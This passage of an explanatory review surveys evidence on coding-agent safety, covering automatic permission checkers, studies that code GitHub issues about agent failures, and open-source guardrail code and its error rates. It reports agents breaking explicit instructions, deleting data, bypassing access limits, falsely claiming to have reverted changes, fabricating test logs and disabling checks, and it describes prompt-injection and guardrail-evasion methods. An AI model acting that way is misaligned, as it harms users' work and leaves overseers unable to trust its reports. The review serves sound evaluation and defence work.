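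Whichever label is used, the change weakens their statement that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Automatic approval became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Claude Code also has a setting that resembles a trust label. Users can list the web domains, cloud storage and code repositories they trust, and the checking model treats everything else as external. The setting applies to these locations but doesn't track where a particular piece of data came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the checking model can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

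### How well people and models check actions

Wang and colleagues undermine their own case for adoption when they describe approval fatigue. A single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of prompts, and users start clicking "allow" without reading. They compare this to browser security warnings and say users click through more than 90 percent of them. For that figure they cite a study of what security analysts think of alarms, which is poor support for a claim about ordinary users.

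Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

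Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published to justify the new default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and developers may take more care with their own projects. But testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that drop better than the artificial setting does, because the setting was the same throughout. If fatigue affects ordinary users in the same way, most of the 21 products relied on a defence that weakens as users answer more prompts.

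The automatic checks have serious weaknesses too. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the agents proposed out-of-scope actions, the products' checkers approved 54 percent of them in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80 percent in Qwen Code (28 of 35) and 93 percent in Codex (78 of 84). The checkers also blocked 10 to 37 percent of the in-scope actions.

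These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89 percent because Anthropic tested plainly dangerous commands, while this study used ordinary actions aimed at the wrong target. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

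Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files, and resubmitted the same actions. The checkers now approved between 8 and 26 percent of the out-of-scope actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger checking model had helped much less. It did not help Codex or Qwen Code, and it reduced errors for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

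This is good evidence for an argument that Wang and colleagues make separately from their counts, which is that no model, however capable, can enforce a limit that exists only in the user's head. Somebody has to state the limit, and a user who states it in the request is in effect writing a short policy.

### Public attacks and private defences

Publication habits may also distort the picture that papers give of defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy research and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

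These figures depend heavily on which overviews are included. One overview of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees that a model will resist certain attacks, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang also counted citations, so the figures cover only the work cited in the overviews, not everything that researchers published. The balance also varied by field. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.1 to 1 at security venues and by at least 4.6 to 1 at three computer-vision conferences. At the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

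Part of the reason is that attacks are easier to publish. An attack needs to work only once to be interesting, while reviewers expect a defence to hold up against many models and attackers. Zhang adds that companies may keep their defences private, whereas outsiders can publish an attack because it exposes a weakness. The literature could then contain many attacks and few defences even if the products were well protected. Zhang supports this with an overview of model theft that reports no known industry defences against several kinds of attack. This is thin evidence, because the overview would report the same thing whether the defences were secret or did not exist.

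Some companies publish details of their defences. Anthropic described how its automatic check works and reported that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The AI Agent Index suggests that such openness is unusual. For the index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 agents up to the end of 2025, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only four sent substantive comments.

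Each agent had eight safety entries, on topics such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself. Many developers rely on safety information about the underlying model, as Leon Staufer explains in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. But an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect what it does, so a model that gives harmless answers in a chat window can still delete files once it has access to them.

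A developer with a blank entry may still have run tests, but customers can't check them, and surveys based on public documents, including the one by Wang and colleagues, will miss defences that companies don't disclose. Users can still describe an agent's failures in public without the developer's help, and researchers have begun to compare papers with the faults users report on GitHub.

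## What forums and issue trackers show when researchers code them

A single forum complaint proves little, but researchers can learn more by collecting thousands of posts and sorting them into categories, a method called coding. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) coded both user reports and academic papers, which let them compare the faults that users of AI programming tools describe with those that researchers study.

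### From 16,586 issues to 547 failures

Researchers first choose which forums or issue trackers to study. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 19 AI coding systems and dropped six agent frameworks because most issues there concerned interface bugs, local set-up errors and similar problems rather than failures of the model. The GitHub issue trackers of the remaining 13 systems gave them 16,586 issues.

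Few teams can read that many posts closely, so researchers then filter them by keyword or with a model. Al Hasan and Biswas had three language models judge each issue and went with the majority, which left 789 issues. Three people then read those, removed set-up errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm, and confirmed 547 safety failures.

To build categories, the first author read 118 issues and wrote down what had gone wrong in each. Two other people practised on 100 issues and then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 on their own. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

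kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90 percent of posts but would have agreed on 80 percent by guessing, kappa is 0.5; perfect agreement gives 1. On the two test sets, kappa against the first author's labels was 0.93 and 1.00, so trained people can apply the categories consistently. But these scores come from only 69 issues, and kappa doesn't measure whether the users described events accurately.

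The coders then merged similar labels into 33 types of risk. Infinite loops and memory leaks, for example, both became "resource exhaustion". They also rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5, where 4 (high) meant severe damage that took a lot of work to repair and 5 (critical) meant immediate, irreversible harm.

Al Hasan and Biswas put papers from 22 leading conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, through a similar process.

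| Step | Number left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues collected | 16,586 | |
| After the models' vote | 789 | 4.8% |
| After human review | 547 | 69.3% |
| High or critical severity | 326 | 59.6% |
| Papers collected | 68,816 | |
| After a search for safety terms | 19,350 | 28.1% |
| After a search for programming terms | 2,302 | 11.9% |
| After the models' vote | 462 | 20.1% |
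| After human review | 148 | 32.0% |

Following citations to and from the 148 papers added another 37, for a total of 185.

Overall, people confirmed 3.3 percent of the issues and kept 0.2 percent of the original papers. Neither figure measures how often agents fail. The 3.3 percent is a share of posts rather than uses, so it would rise if a company moved feature requests to another website, even if its agent behaved exactly as before. The 0.2 percent reflects how much attention this subject gets at conferences that also cover the rest of AI, security and software engineering.

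The 69.3 percent measures how often the models were right about the issues they let through, and about three in ten of those were false alarms. No one reviewed the 15,797 issues that the models rejected. If the models were wrong about 1 percent of those, the study missed about 158 more failures. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they put excluding false alarms ahead of finding every failure.

### What users report and papers leave out

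An issue can have several labels, so the counts below overlap.

| Risk | What it means | Issues (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The agent breaks an explicit instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operation | It permanently deletes code or data without permission | 134 | 0 |
| Authorization bypass | It gets around an access limit | 100 | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | It loses track of earlier work or rules | 89 | 1 |
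| Deception | It reports work that it did not do | 86 | 0 |
| Fabrication | It produces false evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | It exposes passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 13 |
| Insecure practices | It writes working code with security holes | 41 | 0 |
| Package hallucination | It names a package that does not exist | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | It reproduces protected code | 1 | 10 |

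"Deception" and "fabrication" describe the agent's output, not its intent. In one issue from September 2025, a developer told Claude Code to add new code to a live web service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reversed the change, but the change was still in place.

Only two papers cover any of the three most common risks. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to a change in the products. Most of the papers tested models that suggest code, while the users were reporting on agents that edit files and run commands. This explanation is convincing for deletions, since a model that only suggests code can't delete anything. Timing probably matters too. The monthly number of failures in the collection roughly doubled between June and July 2025, and the search for papers ended that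 December, which left little time to study those failures and publish a conference paper about them.

The individual zeros are less reliable. The table shows no papers on insecure practices, yet Al Hasan and Biswas describe "extensive work" on security flaws in generated code when they review earlier research, so a zero can't mean that nobody has published on the subject. They also caution that the two columns come from different collections and are not directly comparable.

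The risks that appear mainly in papers may still affect users. A developer who doesn't recognise copied code won't report it. When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and may fix the mistake before the user notices. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the user sees nothing wrong.

Claude Code also dominates the evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas say that the failures are concentrated in a few tools, such as Claude Code, and attribute this to the tools' popularity and busy issue trackers. All 19 issues they cite as examples come from Claude Code's tracker. Dropping the six agent frameworks probably made the concentration worse, because users are unlikely to report deleted files on the page of a model like Code Llama, which can't run commands by itself. The results are better evidence about Claude Code in 2025 than about coding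 agents in general. They also can't show that Claude Code was less safe than its rivals, because an agent without a public tracker would add no failures to the count, however badly it behaved.

The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on what happened. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of the failures to the agent putting the task ahead of the user's restrictions, and another 122 to shortcuts, such as disabling a check instead of fixing the code that fails it. They illustrate both with the agents' own explanations, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." But a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible answer that is wrong, much as Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Al Hasan and Biswas also examined 15 failures to see whether the model or the software around it was at fault, and blamed the software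 in six. They had dropped the agent frameworks partly to avoid such failures.

### Settings, software and everyday use

Developers mostly reported mundane problems before agents became common. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Voices from the Frontier*, collected all 29,576 topics on OpenAI's developer forum up to July 2024 and coded a sample of 886, with agreement between coders (kappa) of 0.835. Among the 291 relevant topics about ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, half concerned API problems such as error messages and usage limits, and only 16 (5.5 percent) concerned security, privacy or bias. The sample left out topics with an accepted answer, so it under-represents problems that other users could solve.

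People who run open models on their own machines also struggle with set-up. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,302 issues from the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,176, and two rounds of reading left 705 failures. Two people labelled each failure, with agreement (kappa) above 0.92. Crashes made up 61 percent. Another 34 percent were faulty output or behaviour, mostly gibberish, endless repetition and similar problems. The users' hardware and software environment caused 45 percent of the failures, often through software incompatibilities. Wrong settings and other user errors caused about a quarter.

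Qwen accounts for 64 percent of these failures, so one developer's models dominate here as well. But the main result also holds for Llama and DeepSeek. Environment faults and user errors together caused 73 percent of the failures for Qwen, 74 percent for Llama and 58 percent for DeepSeek.

Most of the 705 failures are not safety failures in the ordinary sense, because a model that won't start rarely harms anyone. The 239 cases of faulty output are more relevant. In 41 of them, the cause was a bug in the software that prepares text for the model. The software often mishandled the markers that show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. A researcher testing the same model with the correct software would not see the fault.

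Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe a discussion in which developers warned that a model's template separated speakers with ordinary words. An attacker could type those words to make their own text look like an instruction from the system.

To find security discussions, Nguyen and colleagues collected more than 2.2 million posts from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A search for words such as "vulnerability" matched only about 1 percent of the posts. They then read 100 random posts that contained none of the words and found that 18 concerned security, which suggests that any study relying on keywords alone would miss many discussions. They therefore trained a small language model on posts they had labelled by hand, which brought the total to 312,868 security discussions, or 14 percent of the collection. When they later checked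 a sample of the results, 13.3 percent were false positives. If that rate held throughout, about 40,000 of the discussions would not concern security.

The researchers coded 753 of the discussions in detail. The most common problem was incompatible software, which came up in 35 percent of them. Packages that were outdated, malicious or from untrusted sources came up in 24 percent, and insecure set-up in 22 percent. Some users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had started it with an option that accepts connections from any computer. According to one post, this had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet. Attempts to manipulate a model through its input, including prompt injection, came up in only 8 percent. According to one discussion, simple misspellings could get past a guardrail built to detect prompt injection.

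This ranking depends on Nguyen and colleagues' definition of security, which includes accidents that make a system unavailable, so a crash caused by an unrecognised file type counts. A definition limited to attacks would remove much of their largest category. They did not calculate an agreement score. One author did the coding and another reviewed the categories, which is common in exploratory work but makes the percentages harder to trust.

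A security advisory is a more formal report of a flaw in a software package, listing the affected versions and a severity rating. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. They excluded 35 because the packages had little to do with language models, then sampled 100 of the rest. Two people classified the sample using the OWASP list of risks, with agreement (kappa) of 0.76. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom or too many permissions) in 20, and prompt injection in 18.

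The coding errors behind these flaws were mostly old ones, such as passing unchecked text to a command line. Seven advisories combined three of the OWASP risks. Typically, an attacker's prompt changes what the model sends to a tool, the program passes it on unchecked, and the tool has permission to run it. A developer can block the last two steps with ordinary security practice, even if the model remains open to prompt injection.

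None of the 100 advisories concerned misinformation, but that is weak evidence that misinformation is rare. An advisory normally names a package and the affected versions, and a chatbot's false answer doesn't fit that form. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. The most common risk they identified was unreliability, such as inventing facts or misunderstanding requests, which made up 58 percent of the total. Safety made up 6 percent and privacy 4 percent.

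Li and colleagues used a language model to code entries into seven categories from a US government framework. On 200 entries that people had also coded, the model chose the right category 87 percent of the time. Five of the seven categories each had a share smaller than the 13 percent error rate, so their figures are uncertain. Some categories are also very broad. An entry about a user who couldn't find an app icon for Google's Gemini was coded as a transparency risk. Another, about a user who got Gemini to agree that eggs are a dairy product by insisting on it, was coded as prompt injection, although no untrusted text was involved. Claude had an unusually high share of complaints under "secure and resilient", but many of them were about service interruptions, so someone who saw only the chart could wrongly conclude that Claude was easier to attack.

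All six studies include many failures that involved no attack. This is expected for Al Hasan and Biswas, who set out to study harm during ordinary use. The security studies are better evidence because the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and still found many of the problems in settings, outdated packages and the code around the model. This doesn't show that attacks are rare, because attackers seldom announce their successes and victims may not notice them.

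### The missing denominator

Forums and issue trackers don't record the total number of uses, which is the denominator of a failure rate. The number of failures in a study is the product of four things:

failures counted = uses × share of uses that fail × share of failures that users report × share of reports that the filter catches

A high count of complaints on a forum or issue tracker can mean that a product fails often, that many people use it, or that its users are quick to complain. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know the failure rate, the number of users, or the share of failures that users report. They can estimate how many relevant posts their screening missed by checking a sample of the posts they rejected.

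The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bug fixing and set-up work account for more than 65 percent of the failures in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, and documentation for 8 percent. In their results, they conclude that the risk grows when an agent has more power to change things. That is plausible, but the counts can't establish it. If developers give an agent 100,000 bugs to fix and 10,000 documents to write, and one task in 1,000 of each kind leads to a public report, the tracker will contain 100 reports about bug fixing and 10 about documentation, even though the two are equally risky. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge in their limitations section that their figures are not "comparative risk estimates".

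People are more likely to report a deleted project than a badly named variable, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, so the 60 percent figure for high or critical severity doesn't show that most failures are severe.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found 68 percent fewer failures for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 and took this as a sign that the models had matured. But Llama 3 had been available for less time when they collected the data, and its users may have asked for help elsewhere. Security discussions on Hugging Face grew from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024, but the site had introduced its discussion feature only in late 2022, so growth was almost inevitable.

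Without a count of total tasks, compatible findings can also look contradictory. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents and saw no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs once the request included the relevant rule. Al Hasan and Biswas found 221 reports of agents breaking explicit instructions. If the 384 runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 percent. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 8,000 violations, far more than the 221 reported. The reports also cover older models and longer sessions, in which an agent has more time to lose track of a rule.

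Companies could supply the denominator from their own logs, and researchers can create one by running a fixed number of trials, as Kaya and colleagues did with databases. Even without a denominator, the 134 reports of destructive operations are enough reason to keep a backup that the agent can't reach, because a backup is cheap and the loss may be permanent. But a company considering a costly safeguard, such as human review of every command, needs to know how often the failure happens.

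### Who posts and what they leave out

A small group of committed users can write a large share of a forum's posts. On OpenAI's forum, 75 users with the highest trust level wrote 25,403 of the 169,928 posts, or 15 percent. Hou and colleagues limited this effect by coding whole topics, so an expert who replied 20 times in one discussion didn't count 20 times. Experts still influence which problems get discussed, and beginners may not know enough to describe theirs.

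Angry users are probably over-represented too, since many people write only after they have lost work. The tool that Li and colleagues used to search Reddit adds to this bias because it returns only the top posts for each search. They acknowledge this and also note that Reddit under-represents older people and those who don't speak English.

Some failures go unreported for months because nobody notices them. In one issue, a developer had asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte database. The agent chose a plan that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later, after spending about $2,400. Security holes in generated code can stay hidden even longer.

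Reports often lack the information needed to explain a failure. Users leave out their prompts, sometimes to protect private projects, and few include a full log of what the agent did. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recorded what they could see in each report, such as whether the agent had run commands, rather than guess what the prompts had said. Many reports also don't name the model version. Complaints about agents forgetting earlier work fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, but Al Hasan and Biswas could not tell whether newer models were the reason. Yu and colleagues marked the cause as unknown in only 20 of their 705 cases, but they had already discarded reports in which they could not confirm a failure.

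Several of the studies removed duplicates. Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that a project's maintainers had marked as duplicates or that their own coders recognised as such. Yu and colleagues removed reports that linked to an earlier one, and Li and colleagues removed repeated text. These methods can miss separate accounts of the same event. When attackers hid cryptocurrency-mining software in Ultralytics, a widely used AI package, users reported it on the package's own page and on the pages of other projects that depended on it. Counting each post as an incident would count this attack several times.

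None of the six studies could include threads that users or moderators had deleted before data collection, or conversations in private chat groups and support tickets. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public issue trackers under-represent large companies and problems that organisations resolve internally. For example, a bank whose AI agent deleted customer records would probably call its lawyers and the vendor before opening a public issue.

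AI systems also write some of the posts. Nguyen and colleagues removed 86,421 posts by 36 automated accounts, which they found by searching for "bot" in account names and then checking the matches. This method would miss people who paste in chatbot text. Li and colleagues' list of Reddit communities includes r/SubSimulatorGPT2, where bots based on an old OpenAI model write the posts, so some of their "user-reported" risks may not come from users.

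On GitHub, some people seem to let the agent write up its own failure. One of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas quote contains the first-person sentence "I would have broken a working production system". The agent may have had a better record of its commands than the user did, but it may also have exaggerated the danger to match the user's anger. Coders can't tell which from the text alone. Maintainers could help by asking users who report a failure to attach the agent's command log, with any passwords removed.

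## What open-source guardrail code records

An open-source project's issue tracker and code together show what users complained about and what the developers did in response. This record is especially useful for guardrails because the companies and universities that Strauss and colleagues studied had published very little on moderation and filtering.

When a company announces a guardrail, it usually lists the threats covered and gives a headline score. Its open-source repository also contains the default rules and thresholds, the tests, the change log and users' bug reports. Open-source guardrail projects include NeMo Guardrails from the chip maker NVIDIA, LLM Guard from the security company Protect AI, and a guardrails library from OpenAI. LLM Guard has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, according to AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard*.

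### Where a default threshold comes from

NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* gives two simple rules for spotting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety restrictions. Both rules use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. It is low for ordinary prose and high for random characters.

The first rule divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags the input if the result is above 89.79, the average for a collection of known jailbreaks. On that collection, the rule catches 31.19 percent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44 percent of the other prompts. The second rule looks for near-random text at the start or end of a prompt. Its threshold is the second-lowest score among 50 machine-generated attacks, and NVIDIA reports that it detects 49 of the 50. Choosing the threshold this way guarantees that result,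 so it doesn't show how well the rule detects new attacks.

NVIDIA warns that both rules wrongly flag text far more often when it contains code or isn't in English. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison of three commercial cloud platforms by a security company's research team, found that their filters also often blocked harmless requests to review code.

A repository's automated tests mostly check the software around the detector. NeMo Guardrails, for example, includes a fake language model that developers can use to test their settings. A test that uses this fake model can confirm that the program stops a request once a check has flagged it, but not that a real model would recognise the attack.

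### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant for a refund. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows the stages the request would go through in NeMo Guardrails. The first is an input check, which can allow, change or reject the message. If the shop used OpenAI's library for this check, it would send the message and up to ten earlier turns to a language model, which returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a reason. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* suggests flagging scores of 0.7 or higher. Developers can raise the threshold if the check blocks too many harmless messages, or lower it to catch subtler attacks.

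The assistant then looks up the shop's refund policy, and a retrieval check filters the text before it reaches the main model. Before the model can issue a refund, a tool check determines whether it may use the payment tool and whether the details are valid. This check could also enforce a maximum amount set by the shop. Finally, an output check screens the reply before it goes to the customer.

Many products don't use all of these stages. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output checks as the most common. Neither would have stopped the agent that deleted the PocketOS database, because it did so through a tool call during a routine task. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a way to apply the checks to agents' tool calls at a shared gateway, so developers don't have to add them to each agent.

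The shop also needs a fallback for when a check flags a message, such as refusing or asking the customer to rephrase. Developers more easily overlook what happens when the check itself breaks down. If NeMo Guardrails can't reach its jailbreak detector, it lets the request through and returns no error, so an outage removes the protection "without a visible signal", as NVIDIA puts it. Engineers call this failing open. It may be acceptable for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, but it is a poor choice for one that can send money. For streamed replies, NeMo Guardrails fails closed: since version 0.24.0, it blocks the reply if an output check breaks down.

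Each check also adds delay. OpenAI's jailbreak check typically takes 1.5 seconds with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5. NVIDIA's perplexity rules take about 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor but 2 seconds or more on a CPU. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends these rules as an alternative to asking a language model about every prompt, which "can be expensive". Developers can run checks at the same time so that the customer waits only for the slowest.

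### What developers fixed

Protect AI's *Changelog* for LLM Guard records many attempts to reduce false positives. In September 2023, the developers switched to a prompt-injection model that produced fewer. They also stopped one scanner from treating web addresses as personal data. In May 2024, they raised the gibberish scanner's threshold.

The log also records a fault in two scanners that remove banned words or patterns from text. They removed only the first occurrence (issues 229 and 210), so if a message contained the same account number twice, the second copy could get through. Protect AI fixed this on 19 May 2025. A benchmark of detection rates would not have revealed the fault, because the scanners detected the text but didn't remove every copy.

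NVIDIA found a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. According to its *Release Notes*, NeMo Guardrails treated some unreadable replies from its safety model as passed checks. It could also return a pass when the requested checks could not run on a message. An operator who only counted alarms would not have noticed either fault. Version 0.24.0 fixed both.

In version 0.18.0, NVIDIA added caching to its project to reduce delay and cost. Caching stores the results of checks to avoid repeating them. Protect AI had removed caching from LLM Guard's server in June 2024 because it caused problems when several processes ran at once.

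Meta narrowed what its detector, Prompt Guard, is meant to find. The first version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped this label because the aim proved "too broad to be useful", according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. The second version is meant to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and Meta tells developers on its *Prompt Guard* page to switch to it. This information is useful to anyone planning a similar detector, and to users who might assume from the name that the new version covers everything the old one did.

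Companies that sell closed filters also publish change logs. Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) includes the entry "Fixed tax-related false positives". An entry from September 2026 in Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* mentions only minor updates in response to "reported false positives". Customers learn that there was a problem but can't see what changed, whereas anyone can compare two versions of an open project line by line. Neither kind of log usually gives the number of requests affected, so the denominator is missing here too.

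### Small error rates and rare attacks

Suppose a product runs five checks, each of which wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent. A legitimate request has a 99 percent chance of passing each check, so the share that the five checks wrongly block is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percent

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A nurse's question about overdoses might set off both a self-harm filter and a drugs filter. Five checks that each wrongly block 1 percent of requests would together wrongly block 1 percent if their errors overlapped completely, and 5 percent if they never overlapped. More overlap means fewer legitimate requests are blocked, but the checks may also miss the same harmful requests, in which case the fifth adds little protection.

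The rarity of attacks matters even more. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests:

- 1,000 are attacks, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are legitimate, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.
- The detector is therefore right in 950 of 10,940 alarms, or about 8.7 percent.

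To be right in half of its alarms, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 legitimate request in 1,000.

IBM had this problem with a self-harm detector described in *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On the test data, 96 percent of the detector's alarms were correct. On material that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project, it wrongly flagged only 0.24 percent of harmless passages, but just 37.5 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 1 passage in 700 concerned self-harm. The false alarms did little damage because a team of about ten people reviewed flagged submissions before the project accepted or rejected them, whereas an automatic filter in a chatbot would have blocked harmless messages from real users.

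OpenAI's figures need the same adjustment, because half of the 4,000 conversations it used to test its jailbreak check were attacks. With the default model set to catch 90 percent of attacks, 96.8 percent of the conversations it flagged were attacks. That share would fall to about 3 percent if only 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack.

The default model also caught no attacks when OpenAI set a limit under which it could wrongly flag only 1 percent of harmless conversations. The larger GPT-4.1 caught nearly all of them under the same limit, though it took twice as long. But GPT-4.1 had expanded the harmless examples into full conversations, so they may have been unusually easy for it to recognise.

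### Outside tests and the projects' own figures

LLM Guard uses Protect AI's detector *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, whose page reports that it caught 99.74 percent of attacks in a test on 20,000 prompts. At IBM, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this detector and 14 other defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They used one set of 11,387 prompts, including 1,844 malicious ones, and another of 10,703, including 376 malicious ones.

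*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) used a much smaller set of 480 artificial queries to a programming tutor. In 369 of them, a student tried to trick the tutor, usually into giving away the answer. The other 111 were ordinary questions.

| Guardrail | Tested by | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI detector | Protect AI | 99.7% | about 9% |
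| Protect AI detector | Zizzo and colleagues, first set | 21.7% | about 0.6% |
| Protect AI detector | Zizzo and colleagues, second set | 55.1% | about 1.5% |
| NeMo-style input check | Zizzo and colleagues, first set | 84.7% | about 36% |
| NeMo-style input check | Zizzo and colleagues, second set | 51.9% | about 63% |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced setting | Maiorano | 100% | 16.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | Maiorano | 97.6% | 0% |
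| Prompt Guard 2 | Maiorano | 61.5% | 3.6% |
| Maiorano's own filters | Maiorano | 53.7% | 0% |

The approximate figures in the last column follow from the accuracy, precision and detection rates that each source published.

Much of the gap between Protect AI's 99.7 percent and IBM's 21.7 percent probably comes from different definitions of an attack. Protect AI trained the detector only on prompt injections in English. IBM's test sets also include plainly harmful requests that don't try to override any instructions, which the detector isn't meant to catch. The IBM result is therefore a poor measure of how well the detector catches prompt injection, though it does show that developers shouldn't rely on it to stop harmful requests in general.

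Training data also matters. Zizzo and colleagues trained their own detector from the same family of language models, DeBERTa, and it caught 96 percent of attacks in the first set and 91 percent in the second. It had an advantage in the first set, which came from the same collections as its training data. The open version of a detector may also not be its maker's best. Protect AI, for example, planned to reserve more accurate models for its commercial partners.

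NeMo Guardrails is harder to score because it is a framework whose results depend on the model and instructions a developer gives it. IBM used a modified version of NeMo's instructions with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, while Maiorano used GPT-4.1. Neither set of results gives an error rate for NeMo Guardrails in general.

In Maiorano's tests, NeMo Guardrails blocked 16 percent of ordinary questions on its balanced setting, and Maiorano calls it unsuitable for tutoring for that reason. Its permissive setting blocked none and missed 2.4 percent of attacks, while Maiorano's own filters missed 46.3 percent. One setting of Prompt Guard 2 missed 40.7 percent of attacks and blocked no harmless questions, which contradicts Maiorano's statement that no setting matched those filters without blocking harmless questions.

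The filters are much faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds against about 1.5 seconds for NeMo Guardrails, which also cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries on the balanced setting. But zero false positives on only 111 ordinary questions is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.7 percent. The filters also missed 73.5 percent of attacks in Portuguese, compared with 25.1 percent in English.

Benchmarks can also mislead because they test a guardrail outside the product. Many products add retrieved documents to a user's question, and some pass the combined text to the guardrail. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful questions before and after adding harmless Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9 percent of cases on average, with a range of 3 to 24 percent across models, and 72 percent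 of the changes were from right to wrong. A team that uses retrieval should therefore test its guardrail on the combined text.

### Sharing thresholds and policies

Practitioners also share ready-made checks and settings. The company Guardrails AI runs a catalogue that outsiders can contribute to. One contribution, *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), uses a language model to produce a score and blocks anything above 0.8. The example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses a threshold of 0.5, and Protect AI says of the model behind the scanner, "We are still testing it".

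These thresholds aren't on a common scale, so copying one from another project can be a mistake. Maiorano tuned Prompt Guard 2 on a separate sample, aiming for at most 1 percent false positives, and got a threshold of about 0.03. The detector missed 38 percent of attacks at that threshold, compared with 56 percent at the midpoint, 0.5.

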